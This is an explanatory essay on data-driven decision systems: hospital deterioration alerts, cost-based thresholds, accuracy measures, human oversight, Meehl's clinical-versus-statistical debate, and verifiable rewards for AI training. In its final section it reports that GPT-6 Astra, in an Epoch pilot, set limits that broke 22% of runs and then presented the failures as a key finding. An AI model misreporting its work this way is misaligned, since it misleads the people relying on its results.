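# When data-driven decision systems need specified goals and human oversight

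## What does a learned decision system do, and what must people supply?

A learned decision system is software that turns data about a case into a decision or recommendation, using a rule fitted to past cases. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, lenders use them to predict who will repay, and courts use them to help decide who stays in jail before trial. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), more than 60% of people in the United States live where judges consult risk scores before trial. A score can come from a method as simple as a regression or from a large language model.

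Some automated decision systems don't learn. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a government agency that has its existing eligibility rules written into software. People make the rules, and the software only applies them. Other systems learn to imitate past human judgements, as some essay-grading programs do. Still others search old records for patterns that predict an outcome, and an organisation acts on the prediction.

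A learned decision system finds patterns in records, but people must decide which outcome to predict, which records to use, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and what anyone can do about the answer. Whether the system helps or hurts depends heavily on how well they make these decisions and on who checks the result.

### From a blood test to a bedside visit

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, uses an alert to identify patients on ordinary wards who may soon get much worse. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole system.

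The designers chose a target, the recorded outcome that the system predicts. This was an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or a death on the ward, within 12 hours. They also chose the inputs, the recorded facts about each patient. Kaiser Permanente's list includes lactate and sodium levels, heart rate, age, the time of day and the season. They then used 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013 to fit a logistic regression, a formula that weights the inputs and converts the total into a probability. The patient had deteriorated in 19,153 of those stays, about 3%.

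The formula now runs every hour. When a patient's predicted risk reaches the 8% threshold, an alert goes to an off-site nurse, who reads the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative consultation. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) reports about 16,000 alerts a year.

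Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals where the alert was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not yet running. After adjusting for severity of illness and other factors, Escobar and colleagues estimated a 16% lower risk of death. But Kaiser did not assign patients at random, and the researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower risk. They acknowledge that a broader change in hospital culture may have caused it.

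Newer evidence has the same strength and weakness. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, reported that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals began using the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that comes with a common brand of records software. The alerts go straight to the rapid-response team. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, describes rules that hold back some alerts, for example when the patient has already set one off in the past six hours. Pennic also treats the fall in deaths as proof that the alerts work, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that. The study's senior author credited "the partnership around the algorithm", and the hospitals had trained staff and changed their routines at the same time.

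Designers of similar alerts have chosen different targets and inputs. According to The Hospitalist, the Epic index's target includes a call to the rapid-response team, so the score partly predicts what the hospital's own staff will do. Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* uses patterns in how nurses watch their patients, on the theory that a worried nurse checks more often. A randomised trial of that alert found a 35.6% lower risk of death, which is stronger evidence than there is for either of the other two programmes.

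In Liu and colleagues' notation, the system estimates a risk R(X), the probability of an outcome Y given inputs X. Training supplies only this estimate. If R(X) exceeds a threshold t, the organisation takes a decision D, which may change Y.

### What a mistake costs

Whether 8% is the right threshold for an alert depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are, which can't be determined from the patients' records. A false positive is an alert for a patient who would have been fine, and it takes up some staff time and attention. A false negative is a failure to alert staff about a patient who then deteriorates. Let C_FP and C_FN represent how bad a false positive and a false negative are, respectively.

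Suppose the patient's probability of deteriorating is p. An alert is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when the first figure is below the second, which rearranges to:

act when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is one case of the principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. Here correct decisions have a cost of zero, so the cost of each mistake measures how much worse it is than the correct decision.

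Among 100 patients who each have a 12% risk of deteriorating, about 12 will deteriorate and 88 will not. If missing a patient who deteriorates is nine times as bad as sending a needless alert, sending no alerts causes 12 × 9 = 108 units of harm, while sending alerts for all 100 causes 88. The hospital should therefore send the alerts. The formula gives the same answer, since the 12% risk is above the threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

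Now suppose the hospital is short of nurses, so each needless alert pulls one away from a sick patient, and a miss is only four times as bad as a needless alert. If a needless alert counts as one unit of harm, sending no alerts now does 48 units of harm, while sending them still does 88. The threshold rises to 20%, so the same 100 patients get no alert, although the prediction for each of them is still 12%.

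The formula can also be used in reverse, to get the ratio from the threshold. A threshold of 8% makes sense if a miss is 11.5 times as bad as a needless alert. Escobar and colleagues give no such ratio, but they do report the workload, one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and a hospital might well choose its threshold on that basis. Any threshold still implies a ratio, even if nobody considered it. The default threshold in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, is 50%, which amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably wrong for the task at hand. In its example, approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one, so a lender should refuse anyone with more than about a 17% chance of being a bad risk.

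Choosing whom to help by their predicted risk assumes that acting helps, and helps everyone at risk about equally. Liu and colleagues separate a person's risk if nobody acts from the difference that acting would make. A patient with a 60% risk whom no treatment can save gains little from a rescue team, while a patient with a 10% risk and a treatable infection may gain a lot. Ranking people by risk can therefore produce quite a different list from ranking them by benefit. An organisation may still have good reasons to put the neediest first, but Liu and colleagues want it to state that aim explicitly, because such aims often go unstated.

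### Four measures of accuracy

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard measures with real counts from ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 cancers.

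Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. In a well-calibrated system, about one in ten people with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition. The women had 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

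AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. No woman would then reach the 10% threshold, so none would get the advanced operation. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that a threshold is safe to use, because the cost rule needs probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value do change with the threshold, usually in opposite directions. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested another hospital alert at two thresholds. The alert uses 97 inputs and has an AUC of 0.834. At the lower threshold, its sensitivity was 51.8% and its positive predictive value was 9.0%. At the higher one, sensitivity fell to 38.6%, positive predictive value rose to 14.2%, and the typical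 warning came 5 hours ahead instead of 16. Which threshold is better again depends on how harmful missed cases are compared with false alarms.

None of the four measures can be used to tell whether a system is worth having, so Van Calster and colleagues compare its decisions with what would happen without it. If surgeons had given all 894 women the advanced operation, they would have missed no cancers. Using ADNEX would spare 296 women an operation they did not need but miss 20 who needed it. A 10% threshold treats a miss as nine times as bad as a needless operation, so those 20 misses count as 180 needless operations. The net gain is therefore equivalent to avoiding 116 needless operations, which is a real benefit but smaller than a hospital might expect from an AUC of 0.91.

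### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

Among 100 patients with a true risk of 8%, about eight will deteriorate, and nothing in their records shows which eight. A new kind of input might reduce this randomness in the outcome, but more records of the same kind will not.

A system can also be uncertain because it has few similar cases to learn from. Churpek and colleagues had 901,491 admissions to train their model on, but only 666 were of Pacific Islander patients. When they tested the model elsewhere, its AUC for that group looked good, but the margin of error was about 16 times as wide as for white patients. More data would help here, but it would help less if new patients differed from the old ones in ways that matter, a problem researchers call distribution shift. A probability alone doesn't distinguish chance from ignorance. A 10% probability looks the same on the screen whether it is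 based on thousands of similar patients or on five.

People's preferences are also uncertain. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries where the ADNEX threshold should lie, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts 19 needless operations to treat one cancer, while one who uses 40% accepts three for every two cancers. A woman with a 20% risk would get the advanced operation from the first surgeon and the conservative operation from the second, even if both agreed about her risk. Better prediction cannot resolve this disagreement, so somebody has to decide, ideally together with the woman.

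### Prompts and rewards

Liu and colleagues say their framework covers generative AI as well as older methods. The chain does apply to both, but people state the goal differently. For a risk score, the target is a column in a table of past cases that records whether each patient deteriorated. Someone who asks a language model to flag patients who seem to be getting worse supplies a prompt instead of that column. Developers who train an agent, a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, can supply a reward, which is a score for results they want more of.

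The inputs are then whatever files the model receives, and the actions are whatever its permissions allow, from drafting a note to ordering a transfer. People tend to overlook the consequences of errors. The request to flag patients who seem to be getting worse includes no time limit and no acceptable ratio of missed cases to needless alerts. The model will still flag some patients and not others, so its output implies a threshold that nobody chose.

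### Who acts on the answer

The Kaiser alert has a human in the loop, because a person approves each step before it affects the patient's treatment. If the software instead ordered transfers to intensive care by itself while a nurse watched a screen and could cancel them, there would be a human on the loop. Under full automation, the transfers would go ahead with nobody watching. Designers can also combine these arrangements, for instance by having the system pass its hard cases to a person, which is called deferral.

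A single label, such as "human-reviewed" or "fully automatic", rarely fits a whole system. Kaiser's nurses review the patients whom the software flags, but the decision not to send an alert is fully automatic, and nurses get no prompt to review the other patients. At the 8% threshold, the model's sensitivity is 49%, so about half of the deteriorations it should predict bring no alert. Ward staff still look after those patients in the usual way.

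How much that matters depends on whom the mistake affects. "Vulnerable" here means people for whom an error is seriously harmful and hard to contest or reverse. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* contrasts a borrower who can tell a loan officer that the credit file is wrong with one whose online application has no box for saying so. Even the second borrower may be able to try another lender, but a person wrongly refused state benefits can't apply to another state. Vulnerability depends on the decision as much as on the person, so a rich and well-connected patient is also vulnerable when software fails to send an alert while they are asleep on a ward.

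## When do statistical rules beat expert judgement?

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people. He concluded that formulas do at least as well as experts, and most studies since then have agreed. But this conclusion applies to a narrower range of decisions than supporters of either formulas or experts tend to assume.

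### Meehl's question

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) restates the question as whether a statistical rule or an expert predicts more accurately, given a fixed set of data about a case and a small set of possible outcomes. Meehl had in mind questions such as whether an applicant will do well at law school, or whether a prisoner will commit another crime if paroled.

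The wording excludes many cases. The question must have a short list of possible answers, which rules out "What is troubling this patient?" Someone must also put the data into a form that a machine can read. In 1954 that mostly meant test scores and ticked boxes, but Recht points out that language models can now process the notes in a patient's file, so much more data can be used. Finally, the expert and the rule must work from the same facts. Otherwise the comparison would partly measure which had better information, when Meehl wanted to know which made better use of it.

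Meehl also distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining them. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula as easily as a blood test result can. A prediction is statistical if a fixed procedure based on past rates turns the facts into a forecast, and clinical if an expert does that step informally, in their head.

### From Illinois parole to the meta-analyses

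The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of a large group of men paroled in Illinois, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points went back to crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

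Prison psychiatrists had made their own forecasts from the same files. Recht gives these figures for how often each kind of forecast was right:

| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist 1 | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist 2 | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally (success = 10 points or more) | 86% | 51% |

Accounts of the study differ. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, while Recht counts 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. They also put the psychiatrists slightly ahead at predicting success. Recht's smaller number of men may come from a single prison, since Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, lists a table of Burgess's results for 1,000 cases from Joliet. Both accounts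 agree that the psychiatrists were undecided about some men, while the tally produced a forecast for everyone. Forecasting is easier when hard cases can be skipped, so a near-tie makes the psychiatrists look better than they were.

Although the tally beat the available experts, it was still poor at predicting failure. About half of the men it marked as likely to break parole did not, so a board that refused parole to all of them would have kept many men in prison needlessly.

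In later studies, experts still did not beat statistical rules when they had extra information. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 comparison in which an equation predicted college students' first-year grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. Counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

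A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia reflects even worse on the experts, because the formula relied largely on psychiatric impressions. It combined 30 ratings, some as vague as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Calculations from the breakdown that Grove and Meehl reproduce show that the formula predicted correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. These impressions evidently contained useful information, but the staff did a poor job of combining what they knew.

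Grove and four colleagues published a much larger count in 2000, covering 136 studies of subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and business failure. Six years later Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another, with 48 comparisons. Recht summarises the results:

| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
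| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Grove's team counted a win only when the gap between the rule and the experts was fairly large. Grove and Meehl give the example of a 60% hit rate against 50%, though Recht gives the threshold as about five percentage points. In every study the experts had at least as much information as the rule, and in most they had more. The experts' training and experience made almost no difference to how well they did against the rule. The team had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight studies that experts won had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those wins to chance and to the experts' extra information. They admit that someone inclined to trust experts could instead conclude that judgement is better in a few settings.

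In the larger meta-analysis, a tie was as common as a win for the rule, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl would award ties to the rule because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The cost argument is weaker for modern systems, which, as Recht says, lose accuracy quickly unless someone puts a lot of work into updating them. Rules still beat experts in some newer comparisons, including Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' well-known study of bail decisions.

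### Why scoring by averages favours the rule

Recht argues that these results are unsurprising because the way researchers score statistical rules against experts almost guarantees them. He adapts a standard proof from decision theory, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

Let x be the inputs for a person and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives each person a prediction p. A scoring function S(p, y) measures how bad that prediction was, so lower is better. The forecaster's result is the average over all N people:

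S_avg = (1/N) × Σ S(p, y)

Now put everyone with the same inputs into one group. The forecaster has no way to tell the members of a group apart, so they must all get the same prediction, p(x). Let n_x be the number of people in the group and q_x the share of them for whom the event happens. That share of the group scores S(p(x), 1) and the rest score S(p(x), 0), so the average becomes:

S_avg = Σ (n_x/N) × [q_x × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p(x), 0)]

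where the sum now runs over groups instead of people. The prediction for one group has no effect on the score of any other, so the forecaster can make each bracket as small as possible separately. The only fact about the people that remains inside the bracket is q_x. The best prediction therefore depends on the group's outcome rate and the scoring function, and on nothing else.

Recht's example of a scoring function is the Brier score, (p − y)², the squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y. Suppose 20 men leave prison on parole. Of the ten who had a job before prison, two break parole. Of the ten who had no job, six break parole. A forecaster who gives each man his group's rate predicts 20% for the men who had jobs and 60% for the rest.

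Among the men who had jobs, the two who break parole add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each, and the eight who don't add 0.2² = 0.04 each, which makes 1.6. The same sum for the other group comes to 2.4. The total is 4.0, or 0.2 per man. Other forecasters do worse:

| Forecaster | Had a job | Had no job | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each group's rate | 20% | 60% | 0.200 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 10% | 80% | 0.225 |
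| Ignores jobs | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Is certain about everyone | 0% | 100% | 0.300 |

If every member of a group with outcome rate q is given the same forecast probability p, the group's average Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and nobody who has only these inputs can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for forecasting above or below the group's rate.

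Inconsistency also makes predictions less accurate. An expert might predict 10% for half of the men who had jobs and 30% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to how the men will behave. The average prediction of 20% is exactly right, but each prediction is off by ten points and carries a penalty of 0.01. Grove and Meehl suspect that much of the disagreement between experts and formulas arises because experts weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next.

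The same reasoning works if S measures how bad a mistake is instead of a squared gap, and it then gives the threshold rule for hospital alerts. Recht calls the general pattern "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, the best method is to calculate averages, which is what a statistical rule does.

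The proof shows that the ideal forecaster uses group rates, but studies have to show whether any particular formula comes close to that ideal. Because the outcomes aren't known yet, the forecaster has to estimate their rates from earlier cases, which works only if the new cases resemble the old ones. An expert who knew the accurate rates would do just as well as a formula.

Real rules can't use the full set of groups. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, far more than the number of men in the study, so Burgess had to group the men by their total points. Someone always has to choose how to group people, and different choices give different rates. Grove and Meehl use Meehl, then aged 75, as an example. An actuary could start with the death rate for men of that age, raise it for a damaged heart valve and lower it for a daily five-mile walk. Each figure is correct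 for its own group, but none is Meehl's one true risk. The studies add evidence, which the proof can't supply, that even crude groupings usually match or beat experts in practice.

### The broken leg

Recht's proof requires everyone with the same inputs to get the same prediction, but an expert may notice something that isn't among the inputs. In Grove and Meehl's version of Meehl's famous example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher then learns that the professor has a broken thigh bone and is stuck in a hip cast.

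Anyone who knows about the broken leg will put the chance that the professor goes out near zero, say at 1%. When he stays at home, the formula's Brier score is 0.84², or about 0.71, while the person who overruled it scores 0.0001. The designers could add broken legs to the inputs, but too many rare facts could matter this much for any designer to think of them all. Grove and Meehl concede that such cases may add up to a sizeable group.

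Meehl agreed that a person should overrule the formula in the broken-leg case. But a person who claims to have spotted a broken leg is making a prediction like any other, so we can count how often such claims are right. Meehl thought an expert who says "This time I'm surer" should face the same test.

If an expert and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80, their accuracy can differ only on the other 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. An expert who is right on 12 of those 20 finishes four ahead of the formula, and one who is right on only eight finishes four behind. Experts usually finish level or behind, so the safer conclusion is that overriding the formula seldom helped. Grove and Meehl go further and conclude that experts' overrides tend to be wrong, but level finishes were common, and in those cases the overrides were right about half the time.

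Grove and Meehl acknowledge that a poor overall record can hide some good overrides. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree in 20 cases. Five are broken-leg cases, where the expert is right four times, and in the other 15 the expert is merely inconsistent and is right five times. The expert is right in nine of the 20 cases and the formula in 11. But banning the broken-leg overrides would make the expert's record worse, because it would replace four correct predictions with one.

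Grove and Meehl tentatively advised experts to overrule a formula rarely, and only in clear-cut cases. They knew of no study that had tested this advice, though trials of people working with AI have since produced much more evidence about overrides. They also explain that the original case is clear because anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone agrees on how a hip cast would affect a person's plans for the evening. But when a parole board member senses that a prisoner has changed, the change is hard to verify, and its effect on the prisoner's behaviour is uncertain even if it is real.

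### When intuition deserves trust

Meehl's evidence came largely from psychology, psychiatry and parole, where experts may be at their weakest. Experts in some other fields seem to have remarkable intuition. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who researched errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who researched how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure, tried to work out why the people they studied seemed so different. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

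Expert judgement is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that signs an expert can notice are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of these nurses can spot a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test comes back positive. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, and experience can't make up for that.

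A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, good players win over time because the odds are stable and they see the results of many hands. Even prompt feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

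These conditions help explain why experience helped the experts in Grove's studies so little. A parole board may wait years to find out whether it was right to release someone, and it never finds out how the prisoners it refused would have behaved. Ward nurses often know within hours whether a patient they were worried about got worse. People can feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one, so their confidence can't be used to tell the two apart.

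A trustworthy intuition may still do no better than a statistical rule. If the environment is regular and someone records the useful signs, a statistical system can learn from them too, and it won't get tired. Experts are most likely to add something when a reliable sign isn't recorded, such as a slight change in a baby's colour that a nurse notices.

### What the average leaves out

Meehl's book left open-ended questions to clinicians, along with much of the observing and rating that produces a formula's inputs. In a 1956 article, Meehl wrote that therapists have abilities that are almost impossible to duplicate, because a therapist is "an organism like his client", but that straight prediction is a poor way to show them.

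Some of Meehl's opponents wanted people to make the predictions as well. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He thought the causes lay in that person's own life, and that someone who knew them all could predict the result. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument by saying that doctors also choose treatments by remembering earlier patients. If patients differed too much for earlier cases to be a guide, a doctor's experience would be as useless as statistics.

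Grove and Meehl give a convincing answer to the objection that group rates have no bearing on individuals. They imagine a dictator who forces you to play Russian roulette once, but lets you choose between a revolver with one live round in its six chambers and a revolver with five. The odds would still matter to your choice, even though you are a unique person who will play only once.

The Russian roulette example doesn't answer Recht, who accepts that the rates are useful but objects to treating the average score as the only thing that matters. The odds in Russian roulette describe the one outcome the player cares about, whereas the score in most decisions about people covers only what somebody chose to record. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a child-abuse hotline where staff decide which calls to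 investigate. The models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Staff treated some cases as high-risk when the models did not, and a child can be in danger without needing to leave the family. An investigation in such a case counts as a mistake when judged by the recorded outcome, even if the visit helped the child.

Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes, and that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. Experts may still use their discretion badly, and Burgess promoted the parole tally partly because he hoped it would be fairer and less political than the people it advised. But about half of the men whom the tally marked as likely failures would have kept to their parole. Such a man gains nothing from the tally's better average, and has good reason to want a hearing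 from someone who can consider more than 21 facts.

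## Why does AI do best where success can be checked?

Meehl could compare formulas with experts because the outcomes they predicted eventually became known, such as whether a man on parole returned to crime. AI systems can now write software and prove theorems, which no formula of the 1950s could do, but they still do best when someone can check quickly and easily whether they succeeded. Developers can then train a system by trial and error, and users can discard its failures.

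### Eight criteria from 2017

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) listed eight features of tasks that suited the machine learning of the time. Most of its successes came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples paired with right answers, such as medical records paired with diagnoses. Some of the eight criteria remain much more accurate than others.

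| What suited machine learning in 2017 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Still matters, though language models can take messier inputs |
| Large sets of digital examples | Still matters for risk scores, less where software can check each attempt |
| Clear goals, measures and feedback | Still matters |
| No long chains of reasoning or wide background knowledge | Mostly out of date |
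| No need to explain the decision in detail | Still matters when the decision affects a person |
| Some tolerance for error | Still matters, unless a check catches the errors |
| No rapid change in whatever the system is learning | Still matters |
| No need for dexterity or mobility | Weaker than it was |

The limit on long reasoning has eased the most. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected systems to struggle with video games in which the best move depends on distant events and background knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a test on Slay the Spire, a strategy game with a huge number of possible decision paths. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, top human players still win about 85% of runs, compared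 with 20% for the best model. The change is even clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems.

Dexterity is a less settled case. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed the difficulty more to clumsy robots than to the learning methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that its general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot. A simulation is much more orderly than a kitchen or a hospital ward, so dexterity is still a relevant criterion.

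Stability still matters because a system can only learn from the past. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell explain that spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes. Today's models can cope with some novelty. When Epoch tested them on the sequel to Slay the Spire, which came out this year, the top models did reasonably well. But a game's rules stay the same while the model plays, unlike those of an economy or an epidemic.

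A language model can now explain any decision fluently, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. This hardly matters to a mathematician, who can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. It does matter to a borrower who wants to know why the bank refused a loan, because the borrower has no similar way to check the decision.

### Practice with an automatic marker

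Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's skin cancer example helps explain why clear feedback has become more important since 2017. A system that learns by copying dermatologists' diagnoses may copy their mistakes. If it learns from biopsy results instead, it can become more accurate than the dermatologists.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies this idea to language models. Developers don't need an example of a good answer, only a program that can recognise one. Training repeats a short cycle:

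1. The model receives a problem, such as a piece of software to write, and produces several attempts.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests on the code, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

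In a simple version, the size and direction of the push from attempt i depend on its advantage:

A_i = r_i − r̄

Here r_i is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for the problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did in the two successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only sometimes.

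A checker is just as useful after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a reliable checker will pick out an attempt that worked. Without a checker, a user who picks an attempt at random has only a 1% chance of getting a correct answer. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were right that learned systems make mistakes, but a good checker can make the overall process reliable even if the model often fails.

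### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei made this pattern into a general prediction, the "verifier's law". Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. How well a task suits this kind of training depends on five conditions:

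- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The checker can rank solutions by how good they are.

A task with most of these features is a verifiable task, meaning one whose result people or software can check quickly, cheaply and objectively.

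Fast checking matters because each check gives the model something to learn from. A program that checks an attempt in two seconds can check 43,200 a day, and a thousand copies can check 43 million. Wei contrasts this with a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing checks in advance. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is slow, but a thorough set of tests lets a computer find many of them in seconds. An answer key likewise makes answers in a maths competition quick to check. More tasks therefore become verifiable as people build better checks.

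As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would have trouble becoming popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include few of the tasks needed to find out whether AI does worse when checking is hard. The condition that a task must be "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. It is safer to treat the law as a rule of thumb and to look for tests of work that is hard to check.

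### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics meets Wei's conditions unusually well when proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

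Lean can also make old results easier to verify. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the model's task was to turn it into code that a computer could check.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the code, but people still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted. OpenAI's proof on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind the forces in atomic nuclei, needed experts as well as software. Linford (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the version written for the Lean proof checker while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Experts have much less to read when they can focus on the theorem's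 statement and definitions and let the computer check the steps.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, most of which software can't grade reliably. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

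*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could easily confirm that the experiment had run and produced a report, but it took someone who understood the research to see that the finding was meaningless.

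Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

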